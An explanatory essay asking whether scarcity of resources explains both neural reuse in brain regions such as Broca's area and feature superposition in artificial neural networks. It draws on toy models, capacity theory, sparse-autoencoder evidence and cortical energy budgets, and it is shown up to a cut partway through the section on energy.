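# Does scarcity explain both neural reuse in brains and superposition in artificial networks?

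## What are neural reuse and superposition, and what would it mean for them to share a cause?

Neural reuse is the use of one brain circuit or region for several functions, often while it keeps its original one. Neuroscientists proposed it to explain why brain scans show the same regions active during very different tasks. Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Machine-learning researchers proposed it to explain why single units in trained networks respond to unrelated things. In both fields, a common explanation is that limited resources force each part to serve more than one purpose. Brains have limited energy and tissue, and networks have a limited number of units.

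Some writers have not distinguished the two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) suggests in its introduction that the compressibility of neural networks may help explain why both biological and artificial networks cope with so much information. Whether one explanation covers both depends on what is shared within each system and what is scarce there.

### Broca's area and neural reuse

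Broca's area is a patch of the left frontal lobe that neurologists have linked to language since the nineteenth century. Michael Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), reports that it is also active when people prepare a movement, put actions in sequence, recognise or imitate other people's actions, or imagine a human body in motion. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, searched a large database of brain-imaging results for experiments that reported activity in the rear part of the area. He found 95 language experiments and 203 from other domains, including attention, working memory and the execution of movements. The two searches used different criteria (only the language search required right-handed subjects), so the counts can't be used to rank the region's functions, but they do show that it has many besides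 language.

Anderson explains such findings by separating the low-level operation a circuit performs, its *working*, from the tasks it serves, its *uses*. One proposed working of Broca's area is handling nested sequences. A sentence with a clause in the middle has one sequence inside another, and so does opening a door, switching on the light and closing the door. *Revisiting the relation between syntax, action, and left BA44* (Kemmerer, 2022) reviews the proposal that Brodmann area 44, the rear part of Broca's area, represents both kinds of structure. If the proposal is right, this area has one working and at least two uses, language and action.

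Anderson's theory of how neural reuse arose, the massive redeployment hypothesis, is that evolution will often favour putting existing circuits to new uses over building new ones. He draws three predictions from it. A typical region should serve many kinds of task. Regions that evolved earlier should serve more of them than newer regions, because they have been available for longer. Functions that evolved late, such as language, should use more widely scattered regions than early ones such as vision, because useful circuits already existed in various places by then. In a review of 1,469 experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity, Anderson found that a typical cortical region was active in nine of eleven task domains. The pattern held when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions.

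The link between neural reuse and scarcity is fairly loose, because even within neuroscience "economy" covers more than one kind of saving. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, summarise the hypothesis as an argument from economy: the brain consumes so much energy that reusing a circuit takes less than developing another. Anderson (2010) is more guarded. He writes that total neural mass should stay small and that reuse helps with this, but he objects to the argument that the brain's energy demands favour fewer systems. He thinks they favour compact ones.

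### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one number, called its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the layer's *width*.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a layer of 512 such neurons. One of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages with which a browser asks for a web page. A neuron like this is *polysemantic*: it responds to several unrelated features, whatever the reason. A *specialised* neuron, biological or artificial, has activity that depends on one variable or feature only. Clear cases of specialised neurons are hard to find in language models. *Superposition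 is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 describe some 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2. Only 5,203 of them got a short description that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. (Some of the failures may have been GPT-4's.)

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each neuron in the layer. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, the activation vector *h* is a weighted sum of such directions:

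*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

Here *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* on the current input, *w*ᵢ is its direction, *d* is the number of features, and *m* is the width, which is the number of entries in each direction. In a space of *m* dimensions, at most *m* directions can be at right angles to one another. If *d* is larger than *m*, some directions are not at right angles, and reading off one feature then picks up part of another. This error is called *interference*. The word also applies to brains, when two tasks need the same circuit at once.

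*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, meaning that their inner product is not zero, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value from *h* to within a fixed error. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify. Shi and colleagues note that a set with no more features than the layer has dimensions can meet both conditions. Superposition in the full sense, where the layer holds more features than an orthogonal arrangement could, therefore also requires more recoverable features than dimensions.

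*Feature sparsity*, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, makes recovery possible. If two overlapping features rarely occur together, their overlap rarely does harm. Small networks trained on artificial data learn to superpose features in this way, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

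Polysemantic neurons are easy to observe, but they do not prove superposition. A layer of two neurons can represent two features, each along its own axis, so that each neuron responds to only one feature. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, and adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives back *f*₁ exactly. This is not superposition, because the layer still uses two dimensions to represent two features.

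Shi and colleagues use this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the axes used to read a layer, whereas the overlap between feature directions stays the same under rotation. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but finding such neurons does not show that the layer has more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, so counting them does not measure how short of width a network is.

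### Regions, neurons and directions

Claims of reuse mostly concern brain regions and circuits, while claims of superposition concern directions within a layer, a much finer scale. Even a thousandth of the human cortex contains millions of neurons, and a scanner records their combined effect on blood flow. A region may be active in two tasks because the same neurons are involved in both, or because it contains a separate population for each.

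In Broca's area, recent evidence favours separate populations, at least for language and action. In *High-level language processing regions are not engaged in action observation or imitation*, Pritchett, Hoeflin and colleagues (2018) located each participant's language regions individually by comparing responses to reading sentences and reading pronounceable nonsense words. They then measured those regions while people watched or imitated actions. Across four experiments with 77 people, the language regions inside Broca's area responded little or not at all to the actions. Earlier studies had mostly averaged over participants, which can mislead, as *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, explains. Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, close to areas that respond to any demanding task, so a region drawn at the same coordinates in everyone includes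 some of both.

Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, divide the area into a part that belongs to a language network and a part that belongs to a network for demanding tasks of many kinds. Reuse is still a fair description of the second part, but it looks weaker as an account of syntax. Gallardo, Eichner and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological evolution of language-relevant brain areas*, aligned the brains of nine chimpanzees with a human template. The chimpanzee counterpart of area 44 covered 34% of a human subregion associated with imagining actions but only 3% of the one associated with basic syntax. They conclude that the human area grew forwards to accommodate syntax, which sounds more like new tissue than a second use of old tissue, though they add that their method cannot identify the exact evolutionary process. Kemmerer regards the matter as open, because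 "common" mechanisms for syntax and action could mean the same neurons or separate groups of neurons that perform equivalent computations.

The nearest thing in neuroscience to a polysemantic neuron is a neuron with *mixed selectivity*, which responds to combinations of task variables. For example, a cell might fire for a red light only when the animal has to answer with its left paw. This only partly resembles superposition, which fits many features into few dimensions. As Shi and colleagues describe it, neuroscientists propose that mixed selectivity helps by spreading a population's activity over more dimensions, which makes it easier for a simple linear readout to tell combinations of variables apart. However, mixing can make it harder to recover each variable separately.

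Neural reuse and superposition also differ in whether the things that share a region or neuron must be related. In Anderson's account, a brain region serves two tasks because the same operation is useful in both, so the tasks should have something in common in how they are carried out. In superposition, features that share a neuron, such as Korean text and academic citations, don't need to have any operation in common, and superposition works best when they rarely occur together.

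The two accounts do resemble each other on timing. One objection to neural reuse is that a brain full of shared circuits would suffer from constant interference. Anderson replies that animals seldom face all their problems at once. Bad weather, for example, rarely arrives together with predators and a food shortage. An animal can therefore use the same circuit for different purposes at different moments, and he expects trouble when many demands coincide, as they do when someone operates complicated machinery. This is much the same condition as feature sparsity. But it explains only how a system can share components without constant interference, and scarcity is meant to explain why it shares them at all.

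### Three tests for a common cause

Several resources could be scarce. In a brain, a neuron uses resources even when it is silent (its *upkeep cost*) and more when it fires (its *activity cost*). A connection's *wiring cost*, the material, space and energy it requires, grows with its length. In the usual account of artificial networks, the scarce resource is width, which a designer fixes before training. Shi and colleagues insist that any claim of efficiency name the resource it concerns. Representing many features in a narrow layer saves width, but it may not save numerical precision, parameters or arithmetic.

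Here, neural reuse and superposition would share a cause if the same kind of pressure produced each of them separately, much as the drag of water favoured a similar body shape in sharks and dolphins. The cause would not be a single event with two effects, because no such event connects the evolution of the cortex with the training of a language model. Almost every system is short of some resource, so a claim that scarcity is the shared cause is easy to assert but hard to make precise, and it should have to pass three tests.

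1. **The scarce resource must be of the same kind in both systems.** Suppose that brains share circuits to save the energy of firing, while networks share dimensions because their width is fixed. Both would be economising, but on different things, and a finding about one would give no grounds for expecting anything of the other. A limit on the number of neurons is a closer match for width than a limit on how much they fire.

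2. **Tightening the resource must increase sharing in both.** The tasks have to stay the same meanwhile, or a change in demand could produce the effect. In a network, a researcher can narrow a layer, train again and count the recoverable features per dimension. In an animal, one could restrict energy and count the variables that each neuron carries. Counting tasks per region would be a poorer measure, since a region can gain a task without any single neuron gaining one.

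3. **Relaxing the resource must reduce sharing in both.** This needs a test of its own because sharing can have several sources. If neurons stay polysemantic in a layer with plenty of room, something other than a shortage of width is keeping them so. The time allowed matters as well. A researcher can train a wider network from scratch, whereas extra food for an adult animal reaches a brain that evolution and development have already wired. Continued sharing after a few weeks of plenty would therefore count for less against the claim than continued sharing in a network that had ample width from the start.

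## How does a shortage of width make a network superpose features?

A narrow layer can leave features out instead of superposing them. If the data contain twenty features and the layer has five dimensions, the network could give five features a dimension each and ignore the other fifteen. To find out when networks superpose features instead, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the superposition idea to earlier work on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network, and much of the later theory starts from their model.

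### The toy model

Each input is a list of *d* feature values. Each feature is active with probability *p*. If it is active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise its value is zero. The features are independent of one another, and they are sparse when *p* is small.

The network first compresses the list into the activation vector *h*, the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier, which has only *m* entries, fewer than *d*. The network then tries to rebuild the list. For each feature it takes the inner product of *h* with the feature's direction, adds an adjustable constant *b*ᵢ (the bias), and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

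rebuilt *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the loss, which is the average over inputs of

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − rebuilt *f*ᵢ)²

The researchers choose the importance *I*ᵢ of each feature. It stands in for how much a real network's task depends on that feature.

The inner product *w*ᵢ·*h* is the signal, |*w*ᵢ|²*f*ᵢ, plus the interference, which is the sum of (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ over all other features *j*. Without ReLU, the interference passes straight into the output and always adds more error than representing an extra feature removes. The best linear network therefore represents only the *m* most important features, however sparse the data.

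ReLU changes this because feature values are never negative. Suppose that only feature *j* is active and that its direction points partly away from that of feature *i*. The readout for *i* is then negative, and ReLU turns it into zero, the correct value. So negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. It shrinks the true values too, so the trained networks lengthen their directions to compensate.

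### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, one dimension and no bias. If the network stores the first feature and drops the second, it makes an error only when the second is active, which happens with probability *p*. The squared error is then *f*², where *f* is the second feature's value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of *f*² is 1/3, so the expected loss is *p*/3.

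The network could instead store the two features in opposite directions, with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. Then *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and the readouts are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| Active features | Probability | *h* | Readouts | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | *p*(1 − *p*) | *f*₁ | *f*₁ and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −*f*₂ | 0 and *f*₂ | 0 |
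| Both | *p*² | *f*₁ − *f*₂ | the difference for the larger, 0 for the smaller | twice the square of the smaller value |

Only the last row has errors. The larger feature comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the expected loss is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the expected loss is about 0.0167 from dropping one feature and about 0.0008 from sharing, a twentieth as much.

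By this arithmetic, giving two features opposite directions beats dropping one for any *p* below 1, but it is not always the best arrangement. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath found that when both features are important and often active, the best directions can point the same way, each with a length of about 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. This costs *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which is less than the *p*²/3 for opposite directions once *p* is above 4/7. A network with a bias can reach the same loss by dropping one feature and always guessing its average. So opposite directions are the best of these options only when the features are absent often enough.

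The nonlinear readout is essential even here. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of *h* accounts for only half of the variation in either feature, no matter how sparse the features are.

With more dimensions, the same method works with other arrangements. Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, let a ReLU readout recover any single active feature exactly. But no decoder can tell some combinations of features apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with colours. If red, green and blue take the three directions, a dark red and a medium salmon pink land on the same point, because they differ only by equal amounts of the three colours, which cancel out. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

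### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In a trained toy model, a feature can get its own dimension, share one with other features, or get none. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for a model with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each feature was active from 100% to 1% of inputs.

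In the worked example, suppose that the second feature has importance *I*, less than 1. When the features share, each accounts for half of the unweighted error, so the loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of *Ip*/3. Sharing is therefore better only if *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*). A feature with a tenth of the other's importance shares only if the two are active on fewer than about 18% of inputs; otherwise it is dropped. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, the same limit holds, but the first feature is dropped instead. The trained networks switched abruptly from one outcome to another, as expected if the best arrangement changes wherever two loss curves cross.

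Larger networks behaved similarly. In one experiment, a network had five dimensions for twenty features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network stored the top five at right angles and dropped the others. As the data became sparser, it first added less important features, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, the most important features shared dimensions too.

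The room a feature gets also depends on the other features. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare one.

They also trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network kept, so the number per dimension stayed the same. In this model, sharing is worthwhile only because width is short, but sparsity sets how many features share each dimension. A scarcer resource therefore doesn't always lead to more sharing.

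Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much loss a network can remove. They used a nearly identical model with equally important features, in which the readout raises each value to an odd power *q* instead of applying ReLU. If the feature directions are at right angles, the network can remove an amount of loss proportional to *pm*, as if it stored one feature per dimension. If they overlap and the features are very sparse, it can remove an amount proportional to *pm*^*q*. When *q* is 3, this is as if the layer held *m*³ features. Cubing makes this possible because it shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a signal of 1 unchanged. The gain is smaller when features are active more often, and for well-behaved distributions of feature values it is at most proportional to *m*.

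### Feature capacity and its price

*Feature capacity* is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues introduced the measure under the name of dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, built a theory of sharing on it. For a feature with direction *w*ᵢ,

*C*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

The denominator sums over all features, including *i*, so it contains the numerator and *C*ᵢ is never more than 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, where the inner products are −1/2, each feature has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0 by convention.

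The two halves add up to one dimension and the three two-thirds to two. This is an instance of a general rule: the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its width. To prove it, let *S* be the sum of *w*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ over all features, a matrix with *m* rows and *m* columns. The denominator of *C*ᵢ is then *w*ᵢᵀ*Sw*ᵢ. Assume that the directions span the layer, so that *S* has an inverse. (If they don't, the same argument works in the smaller space that they do span.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

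|*w*ᵢ|⁴ ≤ (*w*ᵢᵀ*Sw*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢᵀ*S*⁻¹*w*ᵢ)

so *C*ᵢ is at most *w*ᵢᵀ*S*⁻¹*w*ᵢ. Adding up these limits over all features gives the trace of *S*⁻¹*S*. This product is the identity matrix, whose trace is *m*.

Capacity is therefore limited, and Scherlis and colleagues ask how a network that minimises its loss would divide it among features. If two features each have part of a dimension, and a little more capacity would lower the loss more for one than for the other, the network could improve by moving some capacity to that one. At the optimum, then, all features with part of a dimension must have the same marginal benefit from extra capacity. This shared value is the *shadow price* of capacity, the amount by which one more unit would lower the loss. A feature keeps a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above the shadow price when it has one, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit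 is below the shadow price from the start.

This rule allows features to share a dimension but does not guarantee that they will. They share only if capacity has diminishing returns, so that the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second. With increasing returns, giving two features half a dimension each is worse than giving one a whole dimension and ignoring the other, so the network never superposes them, however narrow it is.

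To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ*v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², with too few neurons, each of which squares a combination of the inputs. The features *x*ᵢ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The expected loss is

(*κ* − 1) Σᵢ (|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

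where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first part is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is the interference. The number *κ* is the kurtosis of the features, here the average of *x*ᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A high kurtosis gives the first part more weight, so interference matters less by comparison.

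In the solution, a feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above a cutoff *λ*, shares dimensions if its importance is between 2*λ*/(*κ* − 1) and *λ*, and is not represented if its importance is lower. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis *κ* is greater than 3, the value for a normal distribution. Otherwise, the network represents the *m* most important features and leaves out the rest.

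Sparsity is one way to get a high kurtosis. A feature that is zero on 95% of inputs and follows a normal distribution on the rest has a kurtosis of 60, and at that kurtosis features with as little as a thirtieth of the cutoff importance get a share. But sparsity doesn't guarantee a high kurtosis and isn't required for one. A feature that is zero half the time and otherwise +1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 2, too low for sharing in this model. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is practically never exactly zero, but its kurtosis is 6. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model, but the model shows that sharing can depend on the whole distribution of a feature's values, not just on how often it is zero.

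In the model, extra width also changes which features share dimensions, and does not necessarily reduce sharing. Widening a layer lowers the cutoff *λ*, which also lowers the range for sharing. Some features that shared a dimension get their own, while some that had been dropped begin to share. Extra width mainly reduces overlap only when few dropped features are left.

### How much width does recovery need?

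The toy models show which arrangement training tends to find. The minimum width at which any arrangement can work is a separate mathematical question, and the answer depends on how the features are read back. Let *d* be the number of features and *k* the largest number active at once.

With a powerful decoder, a width of about *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed *h*, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable directions, including most random ones, this recovers the true feature values exactly.

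But this means solving a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas the next layer of a network starts by applying one fixed linear map. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a width of about *k*² log *d* is enough for such a map to recover every feature to within a fixed error on every input with at most *k* active features. They also proved that no arrangement works with a width much less than (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*).

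The *k*² comes from interference between features. The readout for one feature picks up a small error from each of the *k* active ones, and in the worst case these errors all have the same sign and add up. To keep their total below *ε*, the overlap between any two feature directions must be below about *ε*/*k*. Fitting *d* directions with overlaps that small takes a width of about log *d* divided by the square of the overlap, so the width grows in proportion to *k*². For a million features with ten active at a time, and ignoring constant factors, the powerful decoder needs a width of about 115 and the linear construction about 1,400. Garg and colleagues found that giving each linear readout a bias and an activation function, as in a real neuron, doesn't help much.

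Both results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width as long as *k* stays fixed. The limit on how many can be active together is tighter.

A network may not need recovery to work for every combination of active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* considers a ReLU readout that only has to tell which features are active. If an adversary chooses the active features, a layer of width *m* can handle on the order of √*m* of them. If the features are active at random, it can handle around *m*/log *d*, because interference from random features partly cancels. So a layer can be wide enough for typical inputs and still fail on particular ones.

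### Why computing takes more width than storing

A layer that only stores features has to keep their values readable, but most layers also compute new features from old ones. Suppose a network has to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are active. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, so *d* features require about *d*²/2 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller one. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two of its features are active. To check a particular pair, the network averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger some of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active at a time. If the inputs are also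 in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

This design was worked out by hand, and the theory describes very large networks. In the simpler case where each input feature has its own axis, the width grows only as (log *d*)⁸, but Shi and colleagues point out that this is already about 25 billion for a million features.

A counting argument also gives a lower limit on the network's size. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, considered networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of *D* such pairs, in any order. There are about *D*! possible orders, so the network's parameters need on the order of *D* log *D* bits to specify which one it computes. A fixed number of layers of width *m* has about *m*² weights per layer. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *D* can't grow faster than *m*²/log *m*.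 Storing the results takes far less width, because the number of sparse on-or-off features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in the family, so a single favourable function may need fewer parameters.

It is less clear whether training finds such shared computations. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, and concluded that it computed in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which slightly mixed the features in the target output. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

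Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean target. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With higher powers of the error, which penalize one large error more than several small ones, the errors became nearly even across features. Under the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. The shortage of neurons was the same throughout, so in this case the loss function determined whether features shared neurons.

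### Evidence from trained language models

Researchers know the features in a toy model, but they have to estimate them in a language model. They usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. One dictionary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats results of this kind as direct evidence of superposition, since the model has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the dictionary has entries.

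The argument is weaker than its numbers make it seem. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and a large one can split a single feature into many entries. Gemma Scope's developers, who built a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, caution that 30 million entries would not show that there are 30 million features. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

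More recently, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) addressed part of this problem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They reasoned that if a model is built from a fixed set of sparse features, a small dictionary should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should find those again, plus rarer ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with some 4,000 entries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't assume sparsity.

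This is good evidence that dictionaries find something real in the models, but less direct evidence about width. Seventy per cent of 4,000 is 2,800 features, and such models typically have thousands of dimensions, so these stable features could in principle fit without superposition. The evidence for more features than dimensions comes from the larger dictionaries, where it is harder to tell features from fragments.

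Gurnee and colleagues (2023, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) looked for neurons that detect compound words in the early layers of language models. Individual neurons responded to a compound but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they tested. This is the pattern we would expect from a feature in superposition, though the study did not try to determine whether the layer held more features than neurons.

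*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives the most quantitative link between superposition and width. It uses a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others. When superposition is weak, the network stores the common features and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. When superposition is strong, the network stores all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Directions spread evenly in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/*m*, so the loss should also fall as 1/*m*, unless a few features are far more common than the rest.

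Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they accounted for the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, the rest fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1/width. The overlaps they measured inside the models also fell roughly as 1/width.

Those measurements cover only the output head, the last matrix in the model, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and scores how likely that token is to come next. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the models have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the head has to use overlapping directions, but this is only weak evidence about abstract features in the middle layers. The larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, so the fit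 can't fully separate the effect of width from that of depth.

The exponent doesn't establish the mechanism either. An earlier theory derives the same 1/width law without superposition, by assuming that many noisy parameters do the same job and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues reply that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found an exponent of 1.3 in a different toy model with superposition, so superposition doesn't always lead to a 1/width law.

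Scarcity alone does not explain how strongly the toy model of Liu and colleagues superposes features. With the same width and data, superposition was weak or strong depending on weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. To get strong superposition reliably, they reversed the setting so that it lengthened short directions. Language models show strong superposition in the head without this reversal, and Liu and colleagues leave open why.

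Packing may also not explain how some features are arranged. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fairly small set of features with human ratings and found that related features have aligned directions. In the packing account, overlap is a drawback that a wider network would avoid. If overlap also encodes that two properties are related, a network might keep some of it however wide it is. Garg and colleagues show that this is mathematically possible. The direction that stores a feature must be nearly at right angles to the directions used to *read* other features, but the storage directions may be close to one another.

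According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from a shortage of width and how much comes from rotated axes or noise in training.

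## Does a limited energy supply favour shared neurons or many quiet ones?

A unit in a network layer takes up one dimension whether or not its activation is zero. A neuron's energy use depends much more on its activity, because the brain uses energy to maintain every neuron and additional energy for each one that fires. If maintenance uses most of the energy, a brain should have few neurons that each serve many functions, which would resemble superposition in a narrow layer. If firing uses most of it, a brain can save energy by having more neurons than necessary and keeping most of them silent.

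### The brain's energy budget

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In other vertebrates, the brain uses 2% to 10% of the body's energy.

Much of this energy goes to pumping sodium out of cells. A neuron at rest keeps a voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. Sodium ions constantly leak in, and a pump uses ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, to push them out. When the neuron fires, a spike (a brief change in voltage) travels along its axon, the output fibre, and more sodium rushes in. At each synapse, the contact with another neuron, the spike may release a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens channels that let sodium into the receiving neuron.

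*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) added up the energy used for signaling in rodent grey matter, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second on average. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised the result.

| Use of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
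| --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potentials of neurons and their supporting cells (glia) | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling glutamate | 6% | 9% |

The main change to the 2001 energy budget was a lower estimate for spikes. The budget had assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a figure from the squid giant axon. Later recordings from mammalian cortical neurons showed only 24% more than the minimum. This lowered the estimated energy use of spikes by 69% and of all signalling by about a third.

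Other figures are still being revised. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* (Karbowski, 2014) traces the low early estimates of synaptic energy use to an assumption that spikes seldom release glutamate. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) adds that the early budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold glutamate. Not everyone uses the revised budget. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still attributes more than half of the brain's energy use to spikes, whereas *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* (2026) attributes 80% to synapses.

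For the question of sharing, the energy used by spikes and synapses can mostly be counted together, since most synaptic currents arise because some neuron has fired. Activity as a whole takes 87% of signalling energy in the older budget and 80% in the newer one. A neuron that fires four times a second therefore uses six or seven times as much energy on activity as on its resting potential by the older figures, and four times as much by the newer ones.

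These percentages leave out housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins, which continues whether or not a neuron fires. Howarth and colleagues assume that housekeeping uses a quarter of the cortex's total energy. If it counts as upkeep, then upkeep uses 40% of the total and activity 60%, so activity uses only 1.5 times as much energy as upkeep. Even with the same energy estimates, then, how large activity's energy use looks beside upkeep depends on what counts as upkeep.

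### How many neurons can fire at once?

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated how much firing the energy supply of the human cortex could support. A human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses and has about 10 centimetres of axon within the grey matter. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat.

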